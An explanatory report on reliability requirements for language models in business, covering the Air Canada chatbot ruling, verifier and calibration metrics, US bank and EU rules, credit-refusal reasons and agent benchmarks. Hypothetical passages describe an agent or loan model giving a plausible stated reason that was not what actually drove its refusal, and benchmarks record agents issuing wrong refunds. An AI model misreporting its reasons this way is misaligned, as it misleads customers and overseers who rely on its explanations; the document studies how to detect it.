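# Reliability requirements for language models in enterprise use, and how verifying their reasoning could support them

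## What a business relies on when it uses a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Businesses use them to answer customers, read contracts, write software and handle insurance claims. An error can cost money, break a legal duty or harm a customer. The business therefore needs evidence that the system is reliable, meaning that it does its task consistently, robustly and predictably under real conditions, and that the harm is limited when it fails. Verifying the model's answers, or the reasoning behind them, before anyone acts on them can provide some of this evidence.

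A small Canadian case shows who pays when an automated answer is wrong. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced bereavement fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page on the same website, but under the policy on that page, the airline did not give the reduction after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets, applied well within the 90 days and got no refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words".

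In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's reply. The airline had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

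The Air Canada decision applies less widely than its reputation suggests. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that it may have been a rule-based program with pre-scripted replies. An airline spokesperson quoted in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* said that the chatbot dated from before generative AI was available. So the case did not concern a language model, and a small-claims ruling settles little for other courts. Still, Air Canada had published the correct rule and had to pay because a customer acted on the wrong one. This risk is harder for a business to control with a language model, because nobody writes the replies in advance and staff cannot proofread them.

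### From predicting text to deciding claims

A language model produces one token, which is a word or piece of a word, in each pass through its layers, and the number of layers is fixed. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass therefore cannot be expected, in general, to solve problems in which the number of steps depends on the problem. A model can get round this limit by writing a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before its answer. Later passes take the partial results in those steps as part of their input. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such steps before it answers.

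An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes actions over several steps. It might look up a record, calculate an amount and then send a payment, using the result of each action to help choose the next.

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to decide 10,000 household claims a month. When nobody checks its decisions, the agent gets 5% of them wrong, or 500 a month. All figures for this insurer are illustrative. The agent reads the policy, which sets out the cover, exclusions and limits, and the claim file, which contains the claim form, photographs, invoices and any expert reports. It can pay the claim, refuse it or refer it to a human claims handler.

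Different mistakes harm different people. If the agent pays a claim that the policy does not cover, the insurer loses the money. If it refuses a covered claim, the policyholder goes without money they are owed, and the insurer may never learn of the error unless that person complains. A needless referral takes up a handler's time and makes the customer wait. An error rate of 5% does not distinguish between these mistakes, though 500 small overpayments are a very different problem from 500 households wrongly turned away. Refusals also lead to disputes. IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI* mentions a class action against the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, which alleges that an algorithm contributed to denials of nursing home care.

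### Four properties of an answer

Suppose a policyholder claims $4,000 for a kitchen floor ruined by water. The policy covers sudden leaks and excludes gradual ones. The file includes a plumber's report that a joint under the sink had been seeping for months. The policyholder reported the damage on day 20, within the policy's 30-day limit. The file also lists two earlier claims, which don't affect cover. The agent refuses the claim and writes out its reasons.

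Four things may or may not be true of that refusal. It may be correct, in that the contract really does allow it. It may be grounded, in that the supplied documents support what the agent states. Its steps may be valid, each following from what precedes it. And the reasoning may be faithful, which means that it reflects what actually led the model to refuse. Each can fail while the other three hold:

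| What happened | Correct | Grounded | Valid steps | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cites the plumber's report and the exclusion, and these led to the refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent cites a photograph of old mould under the sink, but the file holds no such photograph | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent gives the 20 days and the 30-day limit accurately, then concludes that the customer was late | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
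| The agent cites the report and the exclusion, but the two earlier claims led to the refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent cites the report and the exclusion, and these led to the refusal, but the customer had bought extra cover for gradual leaks and the document is missing from the file | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Groundedness and validity are easy to confuse. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) illustrates the difference with a step that puts Albert Einstein's death in 1965. The step is ungrounded if the supplied text gives the year as 1955, and invalid if earlier steps have established that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, because adding those numbers gives 1955. Air Canada's chatbot failed on grounding, at least when measured against the airline's policy page, and comparing its reply with that page, which the reply linked to, would have exposed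 the conflict.

A check against the file can establish that the agent read the documents in it properly, but not that the file was complete, as the missing document in the last row shows.

The refusal that rested on the two earlier claims is hard to detect because nothing in the letter is wrong. A handler who checks it against the file will find a true fact, the right exclusion and a sound inference. To discover the problem, the insurer could delete the earlier claims from the file and run the agent again. If the agent now pays, with the plumber's report still in the file, then the stated reason was not enough to produce the refusal. This matters even though the decision was right, because the next customer with two earlier claims may have had a genuine burst pipe, and the agent may refuse that claim too and give some other plausible reason. Researchers have run many experiments on how often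 a model's written reasoning differs from what produced its answer.

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" in two senses. Lee and Hockenmaier found that it most often means logical consistency between a text and the query or the previous steps, which combines grounding and validity. Other researchers use it to mean an accurate account of the model's internal reasoning process. Only this second sense distinguishes the letter that gives the real reason from the letter that gives a presentable one. A supplier that quotes a faithfulness score could have measured either, so a buyer should ask which.

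Language models can reach correct answers through invalid steps in practice, as well as in invented insurance claims. Lee and Hockenmaier describe shortcut reasoning, in which a model guesses the right answer directly from the question and writes invalid steps to reach it. They cite ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark of step-by-step mathematical solutions, where invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. This figure comes from competition mathematics and doesn't measure the rate in insurance work, but it does show that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues conclude that final-answer accuracy is an inadequate measure because it gives developers little help in finding out why a model succeeds or fails. They want validity and faithfulness measured directly.

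For some outputs, a business needs only the right answer. Few customers will ask why the insurer paid them the right $60. But when the insurer refuses a claim, it needs a good reason, because the reason goes into the letter and the insurer has to defend it if the customer contests it. Sound reasoning also matters for claims that nobody has tested yet, since a right answer reached by bad reasoning gives little assurance that the next answer will be right.

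### Assisted and unattended use

How reliable the insurer's agent must be depends on whether a person approves each output before it takes effect (assisted use) or the output takes effect without approval (unattended use). Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call these augmentation and automation, and argue that reliability requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. In their view, coding assistants came into wide use despite their mistakes because a reviewer can catch them. Without a reviewer, every error takes effect. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

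How much more accuracy a business should require is a matter of judgement. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan that accompanied an earlier draft of the study, suggests that unpredictable errors stop mattering in high-stakes autonomous work when accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. This range is their opinion, not an experimental result. For the illustrative insurer, 99.9% would mean 10 wrong decisions a month instead of 500, and 99.999% would mean about one every ten months. A claim for a freezer of spoiled food hardly needs accuracy at the upper end of the range.

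The pattern of errors matters as well as the accuracy rate. At 95% accuracy, the insurer's agent gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. If all 500 concern water damage, the insurer can send those claims to human handlers and let the agent decide the rest. If the errors are scattered at random, someone has to read all 10,000 files to find them.

Adding a reviewer doesn't remove the problem either. If handlers must approve every decision and they catch 80% of the wrong ones (again an illustrative figure), 100 errors a month still reach customers. Assisted use lowers how reliable the agent must be only to the extent that reviewers catch its errors.

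Real insurers mix the two arrangements. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 for claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Seven agents divide the work, with separate agents for checking cover, checking whether the weather matches the claim, looking for fraud and working out the payout. A person then makes the payment decision. Allianz automates more in German pet insurance. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, and the system routes cases to human experts when it is uncertain. In Australia, according to the same article, potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers.

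That last rule makes sense because a mistaken small payment costs the insurer little, while a mistaken refusal harms the customer. An insurer could therefore reasonably let an agent pay small claims unattended but require a person to approve every refusal. It is harder to judge whether Allianz's systems are accurate enough for their roles, because both articles report how much faster claims now move but not how often the decisions are wrong.

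### How to measure a verifier

An insurer that wants to send only doubtful claims to its handlers needs a way to identify them. It can use a verifier, which is any procedure that accepts or flags an answer or a reasoning step. A verifier may be a rule that compares a payout with the policy limit, a second language model that checks the first one's letter, or a monitor that examines the first model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text.

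Suppose the illustrative insurer's agent has decided 100 claims, 5 wrongly and 95 correctly. Recall is the share of errors that the verifier flags, so if it flags 4 of the 5, recall is 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions that it flags, so if it flags 19 of the 95, that rate is 20%.

Buyers can easily misread the two percentages because they are calculated from different totals. In this example, handlers receive 23 flagged claims, of which only 4 were decided wrongly. Most flags are false even with a recall of 80%, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. The verifier accepts the other 77 claims, one of which was decided wrongly, so the error rate among accepted decisions is about 1.3%.

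A business cannot calculate recall or the false alarm rate from the number of alerts alone. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that a claims tool at the reinsurer Swiss Re generated over 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year. Calculating the tool's recall would also require the total number of frauds, and calculating its false alarm rate would require the number of honest claims and how many of them triggered an alert.

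Both rates also depend on what the insurer counts as an error. The refusal that really rested on two earlier claims counts as correct if the verifier checks only the decision, but as an error if it checks whether the stated reasons were the real ones. A verifier's 80% recall on wrong decisions therefore can't be used to estimate its recall on unfaithful reasons.

Many verifiers give each item a suspicion score, and the insurer chooses the score above which a claim goes to a handler. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate errors from correct items without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct item, so random guessing gives 50%. Suppose two wrong decisions get scores of 0.9 and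 0.4, and three correct ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct decision, the wrong one has the higher score in all but the pair 0.4 and 0.6, so AUROC is five sixths, or about 83%.

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its observed rate of success. If the agent assigns 90% confidence to each of its decisions on 20 claims and 18 are correct, it is calibrated on that group. If only 15 are correct, its success rate is 75% and it is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

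An agent can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC. If it attaches 95% confidence to each of the 100 claims and gets 95 right, it is perfectly calibrated. But its AUROC is 50%, with ties counting as half, because the five wrong decisions have the same score as the right ones. A handler with time to read only 20 of the 100 files could not use those scores to choose which ones to read. In tests of real agents, Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but on one of their two benchmarks the ability to separate successes from failures did not.

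## What law, supervisors and courts require

Recall and false alarm rates measure how well a verifier works, not how many errors a business may let through, and the law rarely sets that limit either. US bank supervision, the European Union's AI Act, US rules on refusing credit and the rules on court filings all require some mix of accuracy, explanation, records and oversight, but none sets an acceptable error rate for a language model. The numbers in them are mostly deadlines, storage periods and size thresholds.

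The four regimes mostly do not apply to the illustrative insurer, since it is not a bank, lends no money and decides only household claims. Its main duties come from its contracts and insurance law. The regimes are still useful to it because they show what evidence an outsider may demand from a business that relies on a model.

### US banks: the guidance and its gap

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 in April 2011. For 15 years it shaped how US banks tested their models. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank supervisor, replaced it with guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such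 as the chance that a borrower will default.

Validation checks whether a model performs as expected and identifies its limits. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides it into three parts. Reviewers assess the model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and data. They compare its outputs with what later happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. They also monitor the model in use, because its performance can worsen as customers, products or markets change. If a model gave each borrower in a group a 2% chance of default and 4% of them defaulted, outcomes analysis would reveal the difference. A review of the model's design might then trace it to data from unusually good years.

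Banks also need someone other than the developers to question the model. Under the guidance, the people who provide this "effective challenge" should have relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get changes made. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the new guidance with SR 11-7, the older text dealt in more detail with separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. The new guidance puts more emphasis on the rigour of the review than on where reviewers sit in the organisation.

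The guidance sets no maximum error rate for either validation or effective challenge. In outcomes analysis, banks check for persistent deviations from performance thresholds they have set themselves. The guidance isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

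A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit score but not a language-model agent that reads the loan application and uses the score. Under the footnote, banks use their own risk management and governance to choose controls for anything outside the guidance's scope. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that the excluded tools are still subject to supervision, because the general expectations for banks cover them.

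The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 fitted language models badly but objects that the agencies put nothing in its place. Under the old guidance, each model had a named owner, an independent validator and performance thresholds. Agents often work in sequence, each using the previous one's output, so an early mistake can spread through a process that no single owner oversees. The article predicts that examiners will ask each bank how it tests its agents and who challenges them, whether or not any guidance tells the bank how to answer.

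Press reports support that prediction. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas. By October, the three agencies were asking more specific questions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), which carried Reuters reporting. They asked what limits banks place on agents, whether banks can track and audit an agent's decisions, and how banks would shut an agent down.

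The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to consult on the gap by issuing a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The agencies do not appear to have published the request by early December 2026. The FDIC published a separate request that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes it as a consultation on how the agency examines banks' information technology.

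### The OCC's framework for examiners

The most detailed official text on language models in US banks is a framework that the OCC (2026) issued alone on November 4, 2026. It is meant to help OCC examiners evaluate "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for artificial intelligence, and mainly covers generative and agentic systems. Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

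The OCC's framework sorts uses into four illustrative risk tiers. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the framework sets no mandatory scoring formula and no fixed controls for any tier. It creates no new duties for banks, and its wording is permissive throughout, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For example, it describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Banks can still use it to learn what an examiner is likely to ask.

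A traditional model gives the same output for the same input, so a bank can validate it before use and then check it periodically. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and its supplier may change it without the bank's involvement. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC recognises in its framework that validating such systems once may not be enough.

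Average error rates can also mislead. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that monitoring may need to address both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. At the illustrative insurer, the overall error rate could stay at 5% while wrongful refusals doubled, if small overpayments fell enough to offset them.

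The framework also distinguishes a person who approves each output before it takes effect from a person who watches the system and can intervene. Either role can be a formality. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), citing the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that a reviewer who just clicks "approve" doesn't count as real oversight. Reviewers need the skills and facts to judge the output, and the power to reject it or stop the system. To demonstrate real oversight, a bank could measure its reviewers' recall, the share of wrong outputs they catch.

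According to Mayer Brown, the framework suggests that a bank may define an agent's permitted actions in testable terms and treat any action outside them as a control failure, even when the outcome looks reasonable. For example, a bank might allow a service agent to answer questions about fees but not to waive them. If the agent waives a fee that a manager would have waived anyway, the customer loses nothing, but the waiver still shows that the bank's limit on the agent failed.

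### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the OCC framework, is binding. Its main duties on accuracy, logging and human oversight apply only to uses it classes as high-risk. These are either AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, or uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, access to public benefits, assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. A system with a use listed in Annex III can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people.

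The list does not include deciding household insurance claims, so the example insurer would not owe these duties for its agent. EU data protection law may still entitle a policyholder to have a person review a fully automated refusal. A bank's use of a language model to assess individual borrowers would be in the high-risk class.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The duties for uses listed in Annex III were due to start in August 2026, but amending legislation that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now start on August 2, 2028. The National Law Review reported both new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

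The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system or has one developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level and declare it, with the metrics used, in the instructions | Follow the instructions, and supply relevant and representative input data where it controls them |
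| Records | Build in automatic logging and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it |
| Explanation | Give deployers the information they need to interpret the output | Tell people that the system is helping to decide about them and, for decisions with significant effects, explain its role and the main elements of the decision on request |

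The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no numerical threshold. What is appropriate depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so the same score could be acceptable for one use and too low for another. Even if a supplier declares 95% accuracy on its own test applications, a bank using the system doesn't know how accurate it will be for the bank's applicants, who may differ from those in the test in income, documents and credit history.

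A business can also become a provider without intending to. If a bank adapts a general-purpose AI system that is not high-risk to assess individual borrowers, it takes on the provider's duties for that use. It has to establish and declare an accuracy level itself, because the original supplier never declared one for lending.

The duty to keep logs supports investigations, but the logs may not record why a system made a decision. If a bank stored the chain of thought that an agent wrote before refusing a loan, the record would prove what the agent wrote, but not that the text reflected how it reached the decision. The Act's right to an explanation, which covers most Annex III uses, does not specify how closely the explanation must match the model's internal process. US credit law is more exact on this point.

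### Reasons for refusing credit

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US law that forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or income from public assistance. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

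The regulation's official commentary also comes close to requiring faithfulness, because the reasons given must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

A plausible explanation can therefore break the rule. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and drafts a letter citing the applicant's short time in her job. She has worked there for only eight months, which many lenders would count against her. The lender reruns the application with eight years in the job, and the model still refuses. It then restores the eight months but removes some payments to a debt counsellor from her bank statements, and the model approves. These results suggest that the payments,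 which the letter didn't mention, were the principal reason for the refusal.

The letter would have misled the applicant, since staying longer in her job would not have got her the loan. The harm is worse if the concealed factor is one the law forbids, such as income from public assistance, because a false but lawful reason could hide discrimination from both the lender and the applicant.

A lender must identify the factors that counted against an applicant, but the commentary does not require it to explain how or why each one did, or to give a complete account of how its model works. The rules describe lenders that use scoring systems, human judgement or both, and a language model that reads a whole application is not clearly either. A lender can calculate how much each factor contributed to a conventional score, but a language model provides no such breakdown. Asking the model for its reasons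 produces more text, which may not reflect how it reached its decision.

Under Regulation B, an inadvertent error, such as a computer malfunction, does not breach the notice rules if the lender had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it and corrects it as soon as possible after discovering it. A lender whose model repeatedly gave the wrong reasons in its letters would struggle to use this defence if it had never tested whether they were the actual reasons.

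Bank examiners also have reason to look at this problem. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), explainability under the OCC framework depends partly on whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for notices of this kind. The framework places real-time credit decisions in its highest risk tier. It also suggests that after a failure, a bank may identify every affected customer and assess the harm to each, which it could do only if it had kept the records. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumers' applications, and the information used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

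### Invented citations in court

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a document to a court certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have support. The rule long predates language models, which can produce convincing citations to cases that do not exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. They had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and stood by those cases after the court questioned whether they existed.

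Later penalties have been higher. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), the California Court of Appeal ordered a lawyer to pay $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false. He had written a draft, used ChatGPT to improve it, and filed the result without reading it. The court warned that no court filing should contain a citation, from any source, that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified.

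Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It held more than 500 cases from around the world by the end of 2025, and the number has kept growing. The count shows that the problem is common, but nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI and how many false citations courts have missed, and neither number is known.

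Courts come closer than the other regimes to demanding zero errors, at least for citations. That standard is practical because anyone can look up whether a case exists. Checking whether a real case supports the lawyer's argument takes longer, since someone has to read it. A program that confirmed only that each case existed would miss real cases that don't support the argument, and the lawyer would still be responsible for those errors.

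### Who sets the error rate

In all four regimes, the person or organisation that uses the output remains responsible for it. A bank can't transfer its legal obligations to its software supplier, a lawyer can't blame ChatGPT, and Air Canada couldn't blame its chatbot. The rules also cover more than the final answer. Supervisors ask how a bank tested a system and who could stop it, Regulation B requires lenders to give the factors behind a refusal, and courts ask whether the lawyer checked the output.

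Where the law sets no acceptable error rate, the business has to choose one and be able to defend it. Senior managers should make this decision, because it concerns how much harm to customers and how much financial loss the organisation will accept. A supplier can report how its system performs, and engineers can estimate how many errors another check would catch, but neither can decide how many customers the business may wrongly turn away.

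The illustrative insurer would do better with a separate limit for each kind of error than with a single percentage. Its managers might tolerate 50 small overpayments a month but no more than five wrongful refusals, because the refusals do more harm. They would also need a rule for when the agent exceeds either limit, such as sending all refusals to human handlers until someone finds the cause. These figures are invented, and another insurer could reasonably choose different ones.

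Meeting such a target would not protect the insurer in every dispute. Jake Moffatt won his case against Air Canada because its chatbot gave him one misleading answer, and he did not have to prove that it was usually wrong. If the insurer refuses a valid claim, the policyholder can likewise enforce the contract, even if the agent decided the other 9,999 claims correctly.

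## Measuring reliability and testing a target

A limit of five wrongful refusals a month helps the illustrative insurer only if the insurer can check whether its agent stays within that limit. Most published tests of agents report average accuracy, the share of tasks the agent completed correctly. But two agents with the same average can behave very differently when given the same task twice.

Suppose two agents both average 80% on a large set of test tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. The second has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. A tester picks a task at random and gives it to each agent five times. The first agent has an 80% chance of succeeding all five times, because it does so whenever the task is one it can do. The second has only about a 33% chance (0.8⁵).

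| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| At least one success in five attempts | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Outcome consistency is a measure from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University. For each task, the tester finds p, the share of runs that succeeded, and calculates (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if exactly half succeed. For the erratic agent, p is 0.8 on every task, so its score is 0.6², or 0.36.

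An insurer that decides each claim once would get 20% of its decisions wrong with either agent. But only the steady agent's errors might follow a pattern that lets the insurer send the risky claims to its handlers. The erratic agent might also pay one policyholder and refuse another with an identical claim. Consistency alone isn't enough, though, since an agent that gets every claim wrong also scores 1 for consistency.

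### Running the same task more than once

Pass^k is the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, and the third row of the table gives pass^5. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the measure for work such as customer service. Researchers who test programming models had long used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense for code, because a programmer can run several attempts and keep the one that works, but an insurer can't do the same when deciding a claim.

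To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes. They then calculate the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. If 6 of 8 runs succeed, 6 of the 56 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 for that task is 11%. The agent's score is again the average over tasks.

The τ-bench tests simulate a customer service desk. One language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle. The agent being tested replies using database tools and a written company policy. It succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and its messages contain the facts the customer needed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that this scoring misses some faults. For example, an agent that issued a return without first asking the customer to confirm would break the policy but could still pass.

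On the retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. An agent with the same average that got the same result every time it tried a given task would have had a pass^8 of 61%, while one with a 61% chance of success on every task would have had a pass^8 of 2%. GPT-4o was between the two, completing some tasks dependably and others only sometimes.

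Newer agents have the same problem. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step work with software products, the best model, Kimi-K3, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.62% of tasks but all three times on only 58.82%. GPT-5.5 fell from 82.97% to 57.59%. Scores that count only the best attempt can also make agents look more alike than they are. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) reports that agents' scores on another benchmark, APIFlow-Bench, spanned 7 percentage points when only the best of five attempts counted and 44 points when all five had to succeed.

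An agent's average success rate can stay almost the same from run to run while its results on individual tasks change. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, reports that GPT-5.4's success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.21 percentage points across three runs of the whole test. The erratic agent's average would be about as stable, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points over 1,000 tasks, even though the agent might succeed at any given task on one run and fail on the next.

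Even small changes in an average score matter when a buyer compares two products. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs of each of six agent set-ups on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of software repair tasks. Each set-up's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points depending on the run. If a supplier announces a two-point improvement after one run, the difference may be due to chance.

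Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in the choice of each token. But the variation in the software tests persisted at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Rabanser and colleagues attribute such differences to causes such as tiny rounding errors that change with the load on the supplier's servers. A bank or insurer therefore can't make an agent repeatable just by lowering the temperature.

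Agents vary in their actions as well as their results. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which question-answering agents took 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, and in which inconsistency predicted failure. It cautions that this pattern may not hold for agents with many tools.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into twelve measures for AI agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The main ones are:

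| Dimension | What the tester does | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Runs each task several times | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks |
| Robustness | Changes the conditions but not the task | Accuracy under the new conditions ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Asks the agent how confident it is | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
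| Safety | Looks for broken rules in each run | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

Consistency also covers how an agent reaches its result and how much time and money it uses. Suppose an agent reads the policy, the claim form and the invoice, and then pays. On the next run it takes the same actions but reads the claim form before the policy. It scores 1 for choosing similar actions but only 0.5 for order, because two of the four positions in the sequence differ. A different order may do no harm, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

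To measure robustness, the testers rephrase instructions, make tools fail or change the format of data. The score is the agent's accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72% when customers word their requests differently, the agent scores 0.9. An agent with only 30% accuracy still gets a perfect 1 if the change doesn't lower it.

The predictability formula penalises confident mistakes most. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. But an agent that states 95% confidence in every claim and gets 95% right scores about 0.95, even though its AUROC is only 50%. A buyer should therefore ask for the AUROC too.

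Safety here means limited harm when an agent breaks a rule, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check. The safety score weights each violation by severity, at 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could hide rare disasters. The safety score can also hide them, since it is 0.99 both for an agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks and for one with high-severity violations in 1%. An insurer should therefore read the list of violations as well as the score.

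### What the Princeton tests found

The Princeton group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The group took 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, with answer keys that other researchers had verified. Each agent did every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the model supported it. The group also gave the agents five paraphrases of each task, some with typos and abbreviations. It changed names and date formats in the data, and injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

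Accuracy rose far more than reliability over the two years of releases. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, accuracy across the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on the structured airline tasks and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

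The clearest gains were in calibration and following rules. The newest models broke far fewer rules on the airline tasks, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation, which should worry any business that wants an agent to make payments.

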